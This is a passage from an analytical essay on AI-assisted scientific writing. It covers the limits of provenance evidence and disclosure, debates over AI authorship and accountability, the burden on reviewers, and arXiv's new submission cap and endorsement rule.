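Drafts, notes and edit histories can show how a document developed, which the finished text can't. After its detector flagged position papers, NeurIPS asked some of their authors for version histories. Schnell recommends collecting such evidence during the work, but warns that people can manipulate some of it. An author could ask a model for a rough draft, a list of objections and five rounds of revisions, then enter them into a document over a week. Honest authors may have no history if they worked on paper or wrote the final version in one go.

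Software can sign a record cryptographically, so that any later change to it is detectable. As Schnell notes, a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true or complete. If an author copies a model's proof from another screen by hand, the software will truthfully record a person typing. Closing that gap requires supervision, as in an examination hall, which is hard to imagine for research that takes a year. (A watermark gives evidence that a model was involved without the author's cooperation, but no account of what the author did.)

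Disclosure is the easiest option, and readers can learn a lot from a candid one. In his own paper, Schnell says that GPT-5.6 Pro connected the subject to statistical decision theory, suggested structures and titles, and drafted some passages. He says that he chose the problem, corrected mathematical errors and rewrote most sections. No detector could recover that history from the text, but readers have to trust his account.

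Few authors seem to disclose AI use. HKUST Library cites research in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI use, but only 1% of 200 papers checked by hand disclosed it. If 22% of those 200 papers involved AI, about 44 should have included a disclosure, but only two did. This is only a rough measure of compliance, because the rules for some papers may not have required authors to declare language editing.

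Authors also have an incentive to hide AI use, because disclosing it may attract extra scrutiny or prejudice and hiding it will probably go undetected. A journal could reduce this problem by asking only for disclosures that affect how reviewers should check the paper, such as whether a model found a proof or wrote the analysis code, and by not counting the answer against the author.

### Whether authorship matters when the content is correct

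Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians have welcomed AI while others call for "total opposition" to its use in their field. It also asks whether a model can be a co-author or the sole author of a paper. Anthropic's December paper takes the answer to be yes. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which Schnell cites, does not accept automated systems as authors and holds people responsible for correctness and citations.

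One reason to care about authorship is credit. A department that hires someone for a brilliant proof hopes for more, and will be disappointed if a model found it. Credit can also be hard to divide. Alpöge wrote that he guided the Riemann project to the right situation and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

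Accountability also matters, since someone has to correct mistakes. A day after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). OpenAI could do this even though none of them had a human author. So a person or organisation has to answer for the paper, but they need not have written it. Schnell similarly compares AI to the algebra program Maple, which can do an essential calculation while the mathematician remains responsible for the result.

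The argument from reviewers' time is harder to answer. When a paper took months to write, authors had a reason not to write a worthless one. Now an author can produce a paper faster than a reviewer can reject it. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks. Even so, the problem is the number of bad papers, and it would be the same if people had written them all without AI.

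A result's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, and even a famous mathematician can be wrong. Per Enflo constructed one of the Banach-space counterexamples in the 1980s. In 2023 he posted a preprint claiming that every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Claude's counterexample shows that he was wrong, so a reader who judged the two papers by reputation would have chosen the wrong one.

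Rules against AI prose also put the greatest burden on people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues' productivity estimates suggest that these authors gain most from the models. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that the shift in style in 2024 was also larger in countries where English is not the native language. They think the models help these researchers meet the demands of English-language publishing, though the new style may be harder for the public to read. Avasthi (2026) argues more broadly that AI-assisted research is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. (Claude organised Avasthi's complaints into a first draft of that post, as its opening note discloses.)

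How much authorship should affect a reader's trust in technical work depends mostly on how much of the work the reader can check. Knowing who wrote a machine-checked counterexample adds almost no reason to believe it. But readers of a trial with 400 patients can't check that the patients existed, so they have to rely on the people who report treating them. Who wrote the text then matters less than whether someone with a reputation to lose will vouch for the data.

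### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv has responded to the volume of submissions with a rule that needs no opinion on who wrote what. The cap of two papers a month per submitter, in force since October 2026, comes with a limit of three active submissions at a time. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went well beyond it. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

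Moderators enforce the limit by counting submissions, so better AI writing can't evade it and nobody risks being falsely accused of using AI. Most researchers will never notice it. Someone who used to post four papers a year, and whose output rose as much as that of the AI adopters Kusumegi and colleagues studied, would now post five or six, well below the 24 allowed. A single submitter would need about 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. AI has made weak papers easier to write, but the limit restores some of the deterrent to posting them, because each one uses up a place that a better paper could have had.

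The limit is crude, though, because it treats a third paper in a month the same whether it is good or bad. Avasthi objects that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that the pace of published science now depends on how many hours volunteer moderators have. Co-authors can also get around the limit by taking turns submitting, as telescoper expected.

arXiv has also made it harder for newcomers to submit. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. This gives moderators someone who vouches for the author, again without a detector, but it favours people who already have contacts in the field. Even with this rule in place, arXiv received a record number of submissions in September, according to Boboris.
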